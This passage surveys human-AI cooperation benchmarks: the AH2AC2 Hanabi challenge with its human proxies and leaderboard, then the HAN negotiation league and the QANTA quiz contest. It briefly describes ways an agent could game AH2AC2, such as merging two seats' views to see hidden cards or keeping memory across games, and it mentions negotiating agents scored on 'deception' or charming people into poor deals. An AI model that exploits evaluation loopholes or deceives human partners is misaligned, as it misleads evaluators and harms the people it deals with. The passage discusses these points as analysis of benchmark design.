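For an example of a finesse, suppose the red stack has reached 1. Alice gives a hint about Cathy's red 3, which can't be played yet. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, sees the 3 but no red 2 in anyone else's hand, so he concludes that Alice must have seen one in his. He plays his newest untouched card without knowing anything else about it, and it is the red 2. Cathy can then play her 3. If Bob had taken the hint literally, he would have had no reason to play that card.

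Fukushima and Puphal measured how much the players in the published AH2AC2 games rely on such meanings. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. They then compared the average of these chances with the actual failure rate. In the 1,858 published two-player games, the average was 27.62 percentage points higher than the actual rate.

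The difference was even larger for cards played just after a hint that touched a different card, as in a finesse: about 49 points for colour hints and 40 for rank hints. These plays made up only about 2% of the total. Choosing games with high scores also favours games with few failed plays, so the figures describe this collection and not Hanabi players in general. Fukushima and Puphal found a very similar pattern in their own sample, but that sample came from the same community, so they describe the results as showing taught play.

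Other players learn other conventions. According to *Tips hanabi*, a guide on Board Game Arena, another popular site, there is no single convention there, and a game in which people mix conventions will fail. Replying to puzzlereed in *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a player called dmpr0 says that most people on that site use a system that overlaps with the H-Group's but differs from it. For example, dmpr0 says, a colour hint that touches the chop does not make it the focus. If a hint points out two red cards, the newest in the hand and the chop, an H-Group player would take it to be about the chop, while a player on Board Game Arena would probably play the newest card. Even some hanab.live players use another system. The two-player conventions that willflame14 describes, with pictures from that site, differ from the H-Group's but share some of their names.

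Many people play Hanabi without written conventions. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls that he and his friends first played the game as a "chaotic party game", with a few rough habits and a lot of guessing, and rarely got a perfect score. An agent that learns to read H-Group hints could do well with the proxies and still confuse players like these.

### The researchers' replies

Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the H-Group's conventions don't restrict the proxies too much. They see the conventions as a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. Players learn these techniques gradually and combine them differently depending on their strength, so the recordings should contain a variety of styles.

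The players' accounts support this. Chen describes a document with 25 levels of conventions and says that experienced players break the rules when the situation demands it, especially in harder variants. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* says that the rules describe only the usual case and that the group sometimes changes old conventions or adds new ones. Skill also varies widely in the community. A player who commented on Chen's post reported that the best members of one group won 80% to 83% of about 200 games, where a win is a perfect 25. The median score in the recorded three-player games was 23, so most of those games were not wins.

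But this is variety within one system. H-Group players at different levels share the ideas of the chop and the focus, so an agent that doesn't know these will have trouble with players at every level. The proxies also may not reproduce the variety in the recordings. A real beginner makes a beginner's mistakes for the whole game, while a proxy trained on everyone's games could play like an expert on one turn and a beginner on the next. Measures that average over thousands of moves would not reveal this inconsistency.

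Dizdarević and colleagues also point out that the proxies can adapt during a game, even though their networks no longer change. A proxy's choices depend on the whole game so far, including its partner's moves. If the partner does something unexpected, the researchers say, the proxy's later choices will reflect that the partner is using a different convention.

The LSTM's running summary makes this possible, but the training gave the proxies little practice at it. They learned first from people who shared a set of conventions and then from games with copies of themselves. Neither stage included a partner whose hints consistently meant something different. The three-player agent trained without a penalty was such a partner, and it did badly with the proxies. But it was also a very poor player, so people might not have done much better with it. Unlike people, the proxies also can't learn from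 one game to the next. Dizdarević and colleagues describe the challenge as one-sided, with only the entrant's agent adapting.

This matters because of how the challenge uses the proxies. In the games that the researchers used to check their predictions, people played with other people who knew the same conventions. In the challenge, the proxies will face agents that give hints no H-Group player would give and ignore hints that any H-Group player would follow. The recordings contain few examples of how a person responds to that. Some people would get annoyed, and others would stop giving clever hints and fall back on simple ones. (More recently, Fukushima and Puphal examined which individual conventions survive in clones of human players.)

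Dizdarević and colleagues call direct play with people "the ultimate validation" of their proxies and leave it to future work. They suggest comparing people's scores and experiences when playing with a proxy and with another person, which would show whether the proxies make convincing teammates. To test whether the proxies also react to an unfamiliar agent as a person would, researchers would need to have the same agents play with both proxies and people.

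## The Hanabi challenge of 2025: registration, remote play and the leaderboard

An entrant in AH2AC2 starts with the 3,079 recorded games that Dizdarević and colleagues published. According to AH2AC2's *Data Details*, each record contains the order of the deck, every move and the final score. This is enough to replay a game and work out what each player could see on every turn. Anyone can download the games before registering. Entrants may divide them into training and validation games as they like, but the organisers recommend using their split because it makes methods easier to compare.

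All of the published games went fairly well, with lowest scores of 13 for two players and 14 for three, compared with 1 and 2 in the private collection. An agent that learns only from the published games will have no examples of human teams doing really badly, although it may well do badly itself with an unfamiliar partner.

### Registration

The team then submits a description of its planned experiment through the challenge website. According to AH2AC2's *Evaluation*, the organisers check that the description is complete and follows the guidelines, and then send the team two keys, which are passwords for the server. The test key gives unlimited practice games with partners that make random moves. A team can use these games to find bugs in its connection, but it can't learn anything about the human proxies from them. The evaluation key is for the official games, and Dizdarević and colleagues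 allow only one run with it.

The organisers call this step pre-registration, which they describe as the gold standard for empirical science. In medicine or psychology, researchers who pre-register a study record their hypothesis, sample size and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can later check whether they changed the hypothesis to fit the results or left out a measurement that went against them. AH2AC2's form is less demanding. Its stated purpose is to help the organisers understand the approach and plan accordingly, and the published procedure has no step for making the team's plan public or comparing it with the agent the team eventually enters.

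The challenge gets some of the same benefits in other ways. The organisers set the number of games and the measures in advance, so a team can't choose whichever measure makes its agent look best. Results go on the leaderboard automatically once a team has finished all its games, which should stop teams from hiding bad ones. But the server reports the score throughout, so a team could watch its average and abandon a run that was going badly. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell, though the organisers could, because they know who holds each key.

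### Playing on the server

The agent runs on the entrant's computer and the proxies run on the organisers' server. AH2AC2's *Evaluation API Guide* describes how they play:

1. The entrant's program asks for the next official game. The server decides how many players there are and which seats the entrant gets.
2. The server sends what the players in those seats can see, along with a list of legal moves.
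3. The program sends back a move. The server then returns the new view, the current score and whether the game is over.
4. When the game ends, the program asks for another one.

A full evaluation consists of 1,000 two-player games and 1,000 three-player games. Entrants can play several games at once, but AH2AC2's *Evaluation Usage Example* recommends fewer than six because connection failures are more likely with more connections.

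The server hides the agent's own cards and the rest of the deck, as the rules of Hanabi require. But in some three-player games the entrant controls two of the three seats and receives both views. Each view shows the other seat's cards, so combining them would reveal both of the entrant's hands. The organisers' sample script avoids this by running a separate copy of the agent for each seat, but the server can't check whether entrants do the same.

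In a three-player game, the entrant can take one seat in three ways and two seats in three ways. If all six arrangements are equally common, it has two seats in half of these games. Three-player scores therefore combine two rather different tests. An agent with one seat joins two proxies that share conventions and may be able to compensate for a weak teammate, as they did for a clone in the organisers' checks. An agent with two seats gets less help and must also cooperate with its own copy.

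After the games with the proxies, entrants can take an optional test on the private games that the organisers set aside. The agent receives everything a person had seen up to some point and gives a probability for each possible next move. It then learns what the person really did and continues from there. If the agent gave probability $p_t$ to the person's actual move on turn $t$, its cross-entropy loss over $N$ turns is

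$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_t$$

A lower loss is better. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, 0.01 adds 4.6, and 0.00001 adds 11.5, so the test heavily penalizes agents that are confident and wrong.

### What a single run prevents

The limit mainly stops entrants from training against the proxies. Each proxy went through 5 billion steps of reinforcement learning. If the official games are about as long as the recorded ones, 1,000 two-player games contain about 65,000 moves, far too few for an agent to learn a best response by ordinary trial and error. The limit also stops a team from entering many versions of its agent and keeping the highest score.

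AH2AC2 doesn't stop an agent from learning during the run. In the test that Bard and colleagues proposed in 2019, the evaluator resets the agent after every trial, but in AH2AC2 the agent's memory is on the entrant's computer. The sample script starts a new agent for each game, but an entrant could write one that keeps its memory between games. Over 1,000 two-player games, such an agent would see the proxies make roughly 33,000 moves, and it might have learned their habits well by the second half of the run. People also learn from one game to the next, so this isn't obviously cheating, but the agent's score would not be comparable with that of one that starts afresh each game.

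A team can also save the proxies' moves and use them to train a model that imitates the proxies. If the organisers later approve another experiment from the same team, its next agent can practise with that model. Even if every team enters only once, the leaderboard shows which methods suit these particular proxies, so later teams can copy those methods.

Nor does the limit prevent agents from specialising in the H-Group's conventions, which entrants can learn from the open games and the group's website.

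### The leaderboard of June 2025

The first leaderboard contained only the organisers' own entries:

| Entry | Two players: mean | Median | Prediction loss | Three players: mean | Median | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – | – |
| BR-BC | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 | 5.97 |
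| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 | 6.40 |
| HDR-IPPO | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 | 0.80 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with H-Group conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 | – |
| Behavioural cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 | 0.70 |
| *For reference: human proxies* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 | 0.62 |
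| *For reference: BR-BC with the full dataset* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 | 7.53 |

BR-BC, HDR-IPPO and behavioural cloning used the open games. Off-Belief Learning, Fictitious Co-Play, Other-Play and self-play used no human data. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games instead of 1,000. The two reference entries had access to the private data and did not compete with the others. Later results go on AH2AC2's public leaderboard, so these figures are a starting point, not the current standings.

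The organisers trained three versions of each entry that used the open games and picked the one with the lowest prediction loss on the validation games. They did not use scores with the proxies to make this choice, so these entries did not benefit from repeated attempts.

A third mistake reduces a game's score to 0, so a median of 0 means that at least half of the games ended that way or without a single point. Other-Play's mean is well below its median because it usually did quite well but sometimes scored 0. It scored 0 in roughly 30% of its two-player games if the rest averaged about 20.

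Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its results in Overcooked might suggest. The organisers gave it 144 practice partners, made up of 36 self-play agents each saved at four stages of training, compared with 96 partners in the original study. They conclude that training with a varied population may not be enough in a complicated game with hidden cards. But computing costs limited them to a single training run, so another run might have done somewhat better or worse.

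### Why Off-Belief Learning led

Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning both try to keep an agent from developing conventions that a stranger could not guess. Other-Play does this by shuffling the card colours separately for each player. If $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the colours and $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' policies, training looks for the policies that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

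In the 2020 experiments by Hu and colleagues, adding Other-Play to one training method raised its average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32.

But shuffling the colours only removes rules that treat the colours differently. One of the Other-Play agents used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This rule works however the colours are labelled, but no new partner would guess it.

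Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. The agent learns to play as well as it can from now on, but it assumes that all moves so far came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$. Ignoring what the partner knew, the probability that the agent holds hand $h$ is then

$$P(h \mid a_1, \ldots, a_t) \propto P(h) \prod_{s=1}^{t} \pi_0(a_s \mid h)$$

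where $a_1$ to $a_t$ are the past moves. At level 1, $\pi_0$ chooses moves at random. A random player is about as likely to give a particular hint whatever the hand, as long as the hint is true. The agent therefore learns almost nothing from a hint except its literal content.

At level 2, $\pi_0$ is the finished level 1 policy, so the agent interprets hints as if they came from a level 1 player. Each later level uses the one before it in the same way. During training, the program repeatedly deals the agent a fictitious hand that fits these assumptions and continues the game from there.

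Suppose the red stack has reached 1, and Alice gets a hint that one of her cards is red. She can't see the other nine red cards, which are two 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a 5. At level 1, she gives her card a 2/9 (22%) chance of being the playable 2. Suppose also that level 1 players point out a playable card four times as often as any other. At level 2, Alice takes this into account, and the probability rises to $(4 \times 2)/(4 \times 2 + 7)$, or 53%. After a few more levels, a colour hint may come to mean "play this card".

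According to *Off-Belief Learning*, the method converges to a unique policy, unlike ordinary self-play. Separately trained agents should therefore end up with the same habits. That alone would not help them play with human proxies, whose habits come from the H-Group. The method seems to have done well because it also produces some of those H-Group habits.

The best evidence comes from Fukushima and Puphal, who looked at cards played immediately after a colour hint touched them and measured how much less often these plays failed than expected from the hints' literal meaning. At level 1, the plays failed only 1 percentage point less often than expected. At level 5, the difference was 40.3 points, almost the same as for people (40.9 points in their own sample and 42.7 in the AH2AC2 games). The agents had reached nearly the same rule as the H-Group without any data from human games.

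Even at level 5, the agents rarely played a card because of a hint about a different card, as in a finesse. People in the AH2AC2 games did this about four times as often and much more successfully. A level 4 agent will probably miss most finesses too. But these plays are rare in the two-player games, so missing them may not lower the score much.

Not understanding finesses may be even less of a handicap with proxies than with people. When Fukushima and Puphal trained their own clones of human players, the clones kept the conventions that people and agents share but lost the ones that only people use. If this also happened to the AH2AC2 proxies, they would rarely attempt a finesse, and an agent that doesn't understand finesses would look like a better partner than it is.

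Some evidence suggests that people like playing with these agents. Hu, Wu and Foerster report in *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans* that many Hanabi players found them more intuitive than earlier agents, but all three also worked on the method.

Off-Belief Learning also has known weaknesses. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, point out that the part of the program that estimates hidden cards must handle situations unlike those it was trained on, and that an unfamiliar partner can cause the same problem during play. Hayler and colleagues add that an agent that treats its partner's past moves as random will ignore any convention the two develop during the game. This limitation matters little when the agent and its partner share most conventions from the start.

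### What the human games added

BR-BC trains with a clone of human players, and its results depend heavily on how much data the clone learned from. With two players, BR-BC scored 19.41 when the clone learned from the open games and 22.59 when it learned from the full dataset. With three players, the score rose from 11.89 to 18.80. HDR-IPPO, the method the organisers used to build the proxies, scored 12.76 with two players after training on 1,000 games. The proxies, built the same way from about 100 times as many games, average 22.76 when playing together.

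Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods can't make good use of a small amount of human data. The results support this for the methods they tried, since all three entries that used the open games scored lower than Off-Belief Learning in the two-player game. But the entries also differed in other ways. The organisers used a finished Off-Belief Learning agent from the earlier project but trained BR-BC themselves, with a network that has no memory of earlier turns. None of the entries combined Off-Belief Learning with the open games, which seems an obvious thing to try. No three-player Off-Belief Learning agent was available, so the comparison covers only the two-player game.

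The 22.59 also slightly overstates how well that BR-BC agent would play with a new person. The agent practised with a clone trained on the same games as the proxies, so its practice partner probably resembled the test partner more than it would resemble a new person. BR-BC had a similar advantage in the Overcooked tests.

### Predicting people and playing with their imitations

Behavioural cloning had the best prediction loss of the competing entries, 0.86 with two players, and the worst score, 2.12. BR-BC had a loss of 10.82 and a score of 19.41. If prediction and play measured the same ability, the entries would rank similarly on both. For the seven two-player entries with both results, the rank correlation is −0.21, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For the six three-player entries, it is −0.14. With so few entries, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero.

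In the prediction test, the clone never has to recover from its own mistakes, because every turn starts from a position that people reached. BR-BC has the opposite strengths because it learned which moves score points with a partner who plays somewhat like a person, and had no reason to choose moves as a person would. The version of BR-BC with 1,000 games picked the person's actual move 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clone.

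BR-BC's loss is also so high partly because its predictions are overconfident. An agent that gives one move a probability of 99.99% gets a huge penalty whenever a person chooses another sensible move. If it spread its probabilities more evenly but kept the same most likely move, it would play the same game and have a much lower loss. The percentage of correct predictions avoids this problem, but the leaderboard doesn't include it.

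The losses are hard to interpret for another reason. One three-player proxy had the person's move as its first choice 43% of the time, among its top three 71% of the time and among its top six 87% of the time. A move outside the top six can't have a probability above 1/7, one in fourth to sixth place can't have more than 1/4, and one in second or third place can't have more than 1/2. The loss must therefore be at least

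$$0.13 \ln 7 + 0.16 \ln 4 + 0.28 \ln 2 \approx 0.67$$

but the reported loss is 0.63. The average probably includes turns when it was somebody else's move and the player could only wait, which are trivial to predict. This shouldn't affect the order of the entries much, but it means that nobody should convert these losses into probabilities.

### How many games are enough?

Some decks are much harder than others, so an agent's average will change if it plays a new set of games. The standard error estimates how large that change typically is. If individual scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error after $n$ games is $s/\sqrt{n}$.

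DeepSeek-R1 with the H-Group conventions has the highest three-player score, 14.62, and HDR-IPPO comes third with 14.03. The leaderboard doesn't give standard deviations, but it is possible to estimate them. Suppose that a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's games ended at zero and the rest scored about 18, for an average of 14.4. Then

$$s \approx 18 \sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 7.2, \qquad \frac{s}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 0.72$$

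If HDR-IPPO's scores vary about as much as DeepSeek-R1's, its standard error over 1,000 games is 0.23. The standard error of the difference is then $\sqrt{0.72^2 + 0.23^2} \approx 0.76$, which is larger than DeepSeek-R1's lead of 0.59. DeepSeek-R1 may be better, but these results don't establish that. Each agent would need to play about 1,200 games for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold.

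Off-Belief Learning's lead over BR-BC is much less likely to be due to chance. Scores between 0 and 25 with an average of $m$ can't have a variance above $m(25-m)$. The lead is 1.63 points, and even with the maximum variance, the standard error of the difference is 0.44. By contrast, Fictitious Co-Play's lead of 0.10 over Other-Play in the two-player game is meaningless, and Other-Play has the higher median.

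The same worst-case calculation shows that the H-Group conventions very probably helped DeepSeek-R1 in the two-player game. Its score rose by 4.48 points, and the standard error of the difference is at most 1.6. In the three-player game, the score rose by only 0.24 points, which could easily be luck.

One benefit of the single run is that a team cannot enter many versions of its agent and report only the best. Based on these figures, a team that did so with 20 equally good versions would gain about 0.4 points by luck if each version played 1,000 games, or 1.3 points if each played 100. With 1,000 games, choosing the luckiest version is a fairly small problem compared with deliberately adapting an agent to the proxies.

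All of this concerns only chance in how the cards are dealt. There are just two proxies for each number of players, and more games with them can't show how well an agent would play with other partners.

### Language models in Hanabi since then

The organisers described the game to DeepSeek-R1 in words and did not train it for Hanabi. It did much better with three players than with two, possibly because two proxies can often keep a game from failing when the third player is weak.

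*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The results are mainly from self-play, in which the same model fills every seat. Each model played ten games at each team size, and teams kept their points after a third mistake.

The researchers compared a minimal prompt with a longer one that also listed what each card could still be, gave general strategy advice and asked the model to work out probabilities. The longer prompt helped most models that reason at length before answering, but made nearly all the others worse. The reasoning models generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others fewer than 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18, while experienced people score about 18 to 23. Grok-3-mini, using the longer prompt, averaged 18.0 with three players and 17.4 with four.

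DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player self-play with the simpler prompt, compared with 5.43 in AH2AC2 a year earlier. Both scores can hold because the partners and the treatment of the third mistake were different. The third mistake matters a lot for a model that scored zero in at least half of its AH2AC2 games. It is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from each difference without results for the other combinations of partner and third-mistake rule.

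Ten games is also a very small sample. In one test, Grok-3-mini averaged 12.2 over ten games, but 13.2 if one game that ended early with 3 points is excluded. Ramesh and colleagues used the same decks for every model, which makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't show how a model would do with other decks.

They also paired different models with each other. These mixed teams reliably scored between the weaker and the stronger model's self-play scores. The language models were probably all trained on similar human writing about Hanabi, which may give them a shared starting point that separately trained self-play agents lack. But cross-play between models doesn't show that they would cooperate as well with people.

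The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do much better, but some of them still have trouble with conventions. In November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported tests on a smaller version of Hanabi, in the same study as the cat-and-dog game. Most failures happened because the players assumed different conventions. Often the player who received a hint relied on the Good Touch Principle, an H-Group convention of hinting only at cards that the team will eventually play, but the player who gave the hint had not followed it.

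Hayler and colleagues gave all the models the same short instruction to avoid any move that relied on an arbitrary convention. This reduced failures in six of the nine test games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have built up a convention as they played. The same instruction might even lower a model's score in AH2AC2, where the proxies already follow many arbitrary conventions.

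## Contests that put real people in the game

Two contests in 2026 used people as players. In the Human-Agent Negotiation league (HAN), each entrant's agent bargained with a person. In QANTA, a quiz competition, the agent joined a human team and suggested answers. Both contests also scored agents automatically.

### Bargaining with a person

HAN belongs to the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which has run since 2010. The two sides take turns. On each turn, a negotiator accepts the other's latest offer, rejects it and makes a counter-offer, or ends the negotiation. Both sides can also write free text, so an agent can explain an offer or try to talk the person into it.

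The negotiators have partly opposed interests, unlike players in Hanabi or Overcooked. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation League Briefing*, which the organisers wrote for human players in a 2025 pilot, gives an example. A person buying goods from an AI seller negotiates the price and quantity. The person can earn up to 100 points, would most like 8 items, and cares three times as much about price as about quantity. If the talks fail, the person gets 7.1 points, the "reserved value". The seller offers 5 items at the top price of $200, which is worth nothing to the person, so they would do better to walk away.

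A lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. But both usually lose something if the talks fail. If the seller cares more about quantity than the buyer does, both can gain by agreeing on a smaller order at a lower price.

ANAC's *HAN 2026 Template Documentation*, the guide for entrants, defines an agent's advantage as

$$\text{advantage} = u(o) - r$$

where $u(o)$ is what the agreement $o$ is worth to the agent and $r$ is the agent's reserved value. An agent with a reserved value of 10 that gets a deal worth 60 has an advantage of 50. If it walks away, its advantage is 0. The guide's test program also reports "deception", meaning how well the agent confuses its opponent's model of what it wants. So a high score in HAN is evidence of good bargaining, which may or may not involve cooperation.

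This is presumably why there were two kinds of winner. According to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026), the organisers announced winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The subjective evaluation uses questionnaires about how people perceived the agent, so it should penalise agents that bully people, but perhaps not those that charm them into a poor deal.

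### Who got to meet people

Entrants uploaded their code for the organisers to run, and could resubmit as often as they liked until the deadline, which ANAC moved from 1 June to 15 June. Agents did not have to use a language model, but any that did had to use the same small one, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Entrants could also negotiate with their own agent through the interface that the human players would see.

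ANAC's *Call for Submissions* describes these stages:

1. Each agent negotiates with language models that simulate people with different personalities.
2. The organisers select agents from this round to negotiate with people recruited online.
3. The results with people decide the finalists and then the winners.

Under this plan, an automatic stage selected the agents that met people. Another version of ANAC's call makes the first stage optional, depending on how many teams enter. Neither version gives the number of sessions per agent, the pay, or how people are matched with agents.

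If researchers use simulated people to choose which agents to test with real people, as in the Overcooked study by Strouse and colleagues, nobody finds out how the rejected agents would have done with real people.

During the season, ANAC also ran frequent online tournaments so that entrants could follow their progress. These were separate from the selection round, but they give an idea of how noisy such a round can be. The last tournament on the leaderboard had 24 agents and 576 negotiations, or 24 per agent. Since 24 × 24 is 576, each negotiation seems to have counted for only one entrant, so the opponents were probably not other entrants. ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* lists the scores, which run from 0 to 10,000 in each negotiation. These are four of the agents, each with the same listed version in all three tournaments:

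| Agent | Tournament 19155 | Tournament 19176 | Tournament 19180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoNegotiator | 21st | 2nd | 3rd |
| hagent | 1st | 13th | 19th |
| Gunner_Agent | 2nd | 21st | 23rd |
| NegotiatorX | 6th | 1st | 2nd |

The wide spread in scores explains these jumps. In the last tournament, Closerv22 came first with an average of 5,948 and a standard deviation of 4,172. Over 24 negotiations, that gives a standard error of $4{,}172/\sqrt{24} \approx 852$. HybridPisaNegotiator came 16th with an average of 4,640 and a standard error of 952. The 1,308-point gap between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{852^2 + 952^2} \approx 1{,}277$, so first and 16th place were only about one standard error apart. If the selection round used as few negotiations, luck would have decided many of the places.

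The tournament opponents may also have conceded much more easily than people would. Of the 23 agents with listed results, 20 earned the full 10,000 points in at least a quarter of their negotiations. Human negotiators seem very unlikely to give in completely that often.

Comparing ANAC's archived final standings with its archived closing leaderboard would give only weak evidence about whether automatic scores predict human ones, because of noise and because the two don't cover the same agents. Closerv22 led the leaderboard, but the official competition list has Closerv23. NegotiatorX was second, but ANAC left it off the list of 19 official entrants after flagging its name as a rule violation. A useful comparison would use scores from the selection round, and the organisers would also have to let a few low-scoring agents negotiate with people.

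Like HAN, the *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* includes people. Agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games with them and with other agents. For 2027, ANAC (2026) has announced a Hybrid Intelligence league in which an agent and a person form a team, negotiate with a third party, and are scored on what they achieve together. That format would be much closer to ad hoc teamwork.

### A quiz with an AI teammate

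QANTA ("Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity") follows the rules of quiz bowl, an American competition for school and university teams. In 2026 it added questions with pictures.

A match has two kinds of question. A tossup is a paragraph of clues that a moderator reads aloud to both teams, usually with the hardest clues first. Anyone can buzz in and interrupt to answer. Each team gets one attempt, and after a wrong answer the other team can hear the rest. The team that answers the tossup correctly then receives a bonus, typically three questions on one theme. According to QANTA's *Rules Overview*, people see a picture while the moderator reads the accompanying text, but computers receive the picture only after the reading ends, which makes up for people's slower reactions.

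According to QANTA's *Computer Teams*, a registered team can build a system on the competition's website by choosing a language model, writing prompts and setting how confident the system must be before it buzzes. The team can also submit a public model through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. For a tossup, the system returns an answer and its confidence after each new piece of the question. For a bonus, it also has to give a short explanation.

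Final systems were due on 17 June. People played in person at the University of Maryland on 27 June and online the next day, and QANTA planned to announce the computer winners on 7 July. The cut-off for the automatic leaderboard was 27 June, so it may include systems submitted too late to play with people.

### The automatic leaderboard

The leaderboard uses a different stand-in for people in each kind of question. For tossups, it uses records of when human players buzzed. A system earns 1 point for a correct answer before the human's buzz, loses half a point for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If its answer is right with probability $p$, buzzing is worth

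$$p - 0.5(1-p) = 1.5p - 0.5$$

on average, which is positive when $p$ is above 1/3. But waiting may be better still. Suppose a system is 60% sure now, so that buzzing is worth 0.4 points, and would be 90% sure after the next clue, when buzzing would be worth 0.85. If there is a 30% chance that the human answers correctly in the meantime, waiting is worth $0.7 \times 0.85 \approx 0.6$ points. If that chance is 60%, waiting is worth only 0.34, and the system should buzz now.

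These recorded buzzes are real human behaviour, which is an advantage over a simulation, but they don't change in response to the opponent. A person who knows that a fast computer is on the other team might take more risks and buzz earlier.

When two systems buzz at the same point, which happens often according to QANTA, the one that is cheaper to run takes precedence. A system has to process the question again each time more of it appears, up to about 20 times per tossup, so the cost of running an expensive model adds up, and it can still lose the tie.

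For bonuses, a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the part of the human teammate. It sees the system's answer, confidence and explanation before it gives a final answer. The main measure, called the effect, is the accuracy of the pair minus the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini alone. These are some of the results from the leaderboard with the June cut-off:

| Bonus system | Parts answered correctly | Effect | Advice adopted |
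|---|---|---|---|
| test-bonus2 | 88.7% | +0.171 | 32.7% |
| QANTA41_Bonus_V1 | 89.1% | +0.164 | 33.8% |
| QANTA_bonus_v1 | 89.8% | +0.158 | 34.2% |
| qb-granite31-8b | 52.2% | −0.156 | 50.0% |
| qb-yi15-9b | 29.8% | −0.260 | 52.4% |

Among the top three, the most accurate system helped least, though the differences are tiny. In the bottom rows, GPT-4o-mini took qb-yi15-9b's advice more than half the time, even though that system got fewer than a third of the parts right, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 26 percentage points. A human captain would probably stop listening to such a teammate after a few bad answers.

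The top systems may help people more or less than they help GPT-4o-mini. A teammate is only useful on questions that the player would otherwise get wrong. Language models probably find many of the same questions hard, while a person might know nothing about opera but recognise a painting at once. Das and Provath (2026) built separate agents for tossups and bonuses because a bonus agent needs both to be right and to get people to adopt its answer, but the leaderboard can only measure whether GPT-4o-mini adopts it.

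### The rounds with people

In the live tournaments, people play with an AI teammate that sees the same clues and offers answers with confidence estimates. QANTA's *Human Teams* lists the possible opponents as other human-AI teams, people playing alone and AI-only systems. For bonuses in 2025, the team could briefly discuss each part. The captain then saw the AI's answer, confidence and explanation and decided what to answer (QANTA, 2025).

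Unlike HAN's call, QANTA's schedule and rules overview list no qualifying stage in which leaderboard scores decide which systems play with people. The live event has placement awards for human teams, while the leaderboard ranks systems, which have separate computer awards, including a class for those under 500 gigabytes. In 2025, a team called Sara's Cias won the in-person event and BlackRaven was the top AI system, according to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*. The team's win neither supports nor contradicts BlackRaven's ranking, because a human team can win through its own knowledge whatever its AI teammate contributes.

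To compare the rankings properly, the organisers would need to estimate how much each system helped the people who used it. They already collect some of the data they would need. The 2025 reports include measures of the AI's contribution and of players' trust in it on bonus questions.

### Recruiting people

HAN's 2025 pilot shows what can go wrong when people take part. It ranked people instead of agents. Attendees at an AI conference in Montreal could negotiate with AI agents as often as they wanted for a share of $1,000, with a limit of five minutes or 100 offers per negotiation. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) reports 1,452 negotiations by 27 people. One person negotiated once and another 203 times, and the five most successful people account for 57% of the negotiations. If the organisers had rated the agents by averaging all the negotiations, they would mostly have measured how the agents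 did against five practised negotiators.

The scoring rule encouraged this. For each of three types of scenario, only a person's three best results counted once they had more than four. If someone scores above 90 by luck in one negotiation out of ten, the chance of at least three such scores is about 0.4% after four negotiations of one type and about 95% after 60. The two winners had played 177 and 203 negotiations, or roughly 60 of each type, and both averaged over 95 points. They may well have been excellent negotiators, but it's impossible to tell from these scores how much was due to skill and how much to persistence.

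One version of the 2026 call offered prizes for human negotiators and included a similar "best *m* sessions" rule, so that people could practise without losing points for early mistakes. The rule is reasonable for ranking people but would be a bad way to rate agents, because a person's best sessions will often be ones in which the agent did badly.

Payment affects how people play. A prize for the highest score gives them a reason to take the game seriously, but also to keep playing until they get lucky. A fixed fee per session rewards people for finishing quickly, so they may accept the first tolerable offer.

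People also have to know what they are agreeing to, particularly when strangers have written agents that try to persuade them. The pilot required players to be at least 18, sign a consent form, and fill in questionnaires before and after. QANTA's players can be younger, since TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* invites high school students, whose parents would normally also have to consent to a research study.

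### Comparing agents fairly

Suppose the organisers of a negotiation contest want to compare two agents, A and B, and recruit four people. In a first session, A would get 70 points from Ana, who is new to bargaining, 60 from Ben, 40 from Cleo and 30 from Dev, an expert. B is a better negotiator and would get 10 points more from each person.

If the organisers assign agent A to the first two people who sign up, Ana and Ben, it averages 65 points. Agent B negotiates with Cleo and Dev and averages 45, so it seems 20 points worse than A even though it is the better agent.

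Random assignment prevents the organisers from systematically favouring one agent. The four people can be assigned two to each agent in six ways, which would give B a measured lead of −20, 0, 10, 10, 20 or 40 points. The average is 10, which is correct, but the organisers get only one of the six results. Four people are too few for such differences in skill to even out, as they mostly would with hundreds.

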